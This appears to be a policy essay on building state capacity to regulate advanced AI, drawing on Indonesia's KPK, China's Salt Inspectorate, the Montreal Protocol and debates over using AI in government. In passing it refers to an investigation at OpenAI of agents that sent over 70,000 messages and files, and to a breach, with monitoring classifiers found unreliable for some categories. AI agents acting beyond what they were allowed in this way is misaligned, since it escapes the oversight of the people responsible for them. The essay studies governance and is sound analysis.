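A state can have one very good agency without being good in general. Indonesia ranked among the most corrupt countries on Transparency International's index in 2002, when it passed a law to create the Corruption Eradication Commission, or KPK. The KPK could choose its own staff, pay them more than ordinary civil servants, tap phones and bring its own prosecutions in a special court. In 2009 it won a conviction against Aulia Pohan, a former deputy governor of the central bank whose daughter had married the president's son. It later won convictions against ministers and a speaker of parliament. An AI regulator would need similar independence to halt a model made by a political donor.

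The KPK's success also made it enemies. In 2019 parliament turned the KPK's staff into ordinary civil servants and required it to get a new board's permission to tap phones. Two years later the KPK's own leaders dismissed more than 50 employees, including well-known investigators, after a civics test that critics considered a pretext.

Research on unusually effective government offices suggests that hiring matters a great deal. *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), by the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell, examines such offices in Ghana. They tended to be small and to have some control over whom they hired, so people who took the work seriously could gather in one place and reinforce each other's habits. This model suits AI regulation, which needs hundreds of experts rather than tens of thousands of inspectors.

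An agency also needs protectors. Julia Strauss's *Strong Institutions in Weak Polities* (1998) describes China's Salt Inspectorate, which the government set up in 1913 because foreign banks wanted the salt tax as security for a loan. Chinese and foreign officials ran it together. It recruited by examination, paid well and collected taxes effectively while much of the state was falling apart. The Nationalists abolished it in 1927 but soon brought it back because they needed the money. A government would have no such financial reason to protect an AI regulator, since a halt would reduce its tax revenue and anger its friends. The regulator would have to rely on public support, which had helped the KPK survive several earlier attempts to weaken it.

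Governments can gain technical skill faster than independence. Britain hired more than 100 technical staff for its AI institute in about two years, while seven years passed between the founding law of Indonesia's KPK and the conviction of the president's relative. Australia will first have to find its experts. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asking where those experts are in the plan.

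The PM&C review recommends exchanging staff with AI companies. It also recommends encouraging those companies to set up research in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. Both could help officials learn, but they would also give companies leverage over Australia. A government trying to attract a company's AI laboratory has a reason not to fine that company, and an examiner on loan from a company may go easy on it if they expect to return.

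### Rules at home before a treaty

Ngo thinks Plan A gets the order wrong. Even if the United States and China eventually need a treaty with thorough verification, he argues, it would be much sturdier if it grew out of domestic rules they already had. A deal that leaders imposed from the top could also help them gain power over their own citizens.

Ngo expects both governments to have domestic reasons for caution well before superintelligence. American Republicans remember social media companies censoring them and fear that AI companies will do the same, while Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders care a great deal about stability, and powerful AI could give ordinary people new ways to express discontent. He therefore doubts that the two countries will race as hard as Plan A assumes. He also worries that safety advocates make a race more likely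 by talking about it as the default.

Kokotajlo has come round to much of this, and now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

The Montreal Protocol gives this idea some support. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty. By 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was calling for international limits. American producers expected more rules at home and did not want foreign rivals to escape them, though DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes. An AI developer under strict American rules would similarly have a reason to lobby for a treaty that bound its Chinese competitors, but it might be cheaper to lobby for repeal of the American rules.

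Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after the United States had given up its own. Senator Joni Ernst raised a similar objection at the September hearing, saying that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. His point suggests that China will probably regulate public AI services, but a government can control chatbots strictly while its own laboratories work at full speed.

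Domestic politics also may not produce rules as easily as Ngo hopes. Two parties can fear AI and still disagree about which company to restrain, particularly as companies become associated with one party. Rules that treat all developers alike might be easier to pass than a new agency that the other party could one day control.

### AI in government

AI might help governments make better use of the little time it leaves them. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, the legal scholar Caputo (2025) expects officials to hand more of the work of governing AI to AI systems as those systems improve. He warns that officials may not understand an AI's decisions or be able to tell whether it is serving their interests. In a later, more hopeful essay, he argues that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and decide, and could make their reasoning easier for outsiders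 to check.

The investigation at OpenAI suggests that he is right about capacity. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, three people would have needed about 24 working days just to read them. Wijk and colleagues could sort them much faster because they had automated classifiers and OpenAI gave them unusually generous access to computing, but they found the classifiers unreliable for some categories.

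The economist Broughel (2026) replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that better tools do not change what officials want. An agency may reach its real decision privately and then write reasons for the public. AI would help it write more convincing reasons for the same decision. For example, the minister who sends a finding against a donor's model back for further study could use AI to attach 200 pages of respectable technical doubts.

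Broughel adds that AI could make it harder for agencies to learn from outsiders. American agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and in a government survey of 52 offices, almost all said comments had led to some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it was a sign that the sender knew something or had something at stake. Suppose an agency receives 100 expert-looking comments, 60 of them from informed people. If uninformed people use AI to send 1,000 more that are equally polished, an official who reads 50 at random will see about three informed comments instead of 30. Informed people may then stop bothering to write.

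An AI regulator would mostly deal with a few developers it already knew, so it could cope with this better than most agencies. This would be a bigger problem for Plan A, which relies on outsiders to spot dangers in published research. A company could hide a real warning among thousands of plausible false ones.

Caputo answers that Congress, courts and the public could use AI too. A court might use it to compare the minister's treatment of the donor's model with every earlier case and find that he had never before considered such doubts important. This would be a real check if the court could see the files and was willing to rule against him. Caputo agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI would make them more likely.

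Replacing human officials with AI could also remove a protection, because humans can refuse orders they object to. Several prosecutors resigned in 2025 rather than drop the case against New York's mayor, but an AI system might follow the new instruction. Schneier, in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, warns that whoever controlled an automated enforcement agency could make it target or ignore any company on a whim. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, still think good uses are possible. They blame DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, for avoiding transparency rules while the administration fired independent inspectors. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could make a state despotic or leave it too weak to govern private groups with powerful AI of their own.

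Plan A's AI advisers may come too late for the decision in 2029, and in its scenario AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037. After that, a leader who meant to cheat on the deal would need an excuse for refusing a test. McCluskey gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time. He thinks AI will make political decisions more thoughtful, but only just soon enough to help. He expects AI to be of little use in enforcing the deal at first.

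### What could arrive by 2028

The times below are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Route | What it could deliver first | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis | Political will | Months, but nobody can choose when it starts | It may come too late or fade |
| One strong agency | Skilled examiners | About two years, longer for real independence | Leaders can weaken it |
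| Domestic rules | Simple limits on developers | One to two years | Rivals abroad may not follow |
| AI in government | Faster analysis of records | Already possible | It does not change what officials want |

AI tools will arrive first, but they can only help officials find dangers. Domestic rules are the earliest measure on the list that could stop a developer. If Congress began in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did after Enron, it would pass a law around September 2027. Inspectors could then start work in the second half of 2028, just before Kokotajlo's median date and perhaps slightly after Hobbhahn's. Congress would probably need another scare to move that fast.

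A treaty would almost certainly take longer. Talks that began in 2027 and lasted as long as those for the INF Treaty would end in 2033. Even Plan A's deal, which starts in 2029, would come slightly too late if Kokotajlo's median is right.

The simplest rules could give slower reforms time to take effect. Suppose Kokotajlo's proposed limit on research computing began at the end of September 2027 and slowed AI progress by 25 to 50%, as he guesses it would. The 15 months of progress left before his median date would then take 20 to 30 months. An agency that needed until 2029 to become competent might be ready in time.
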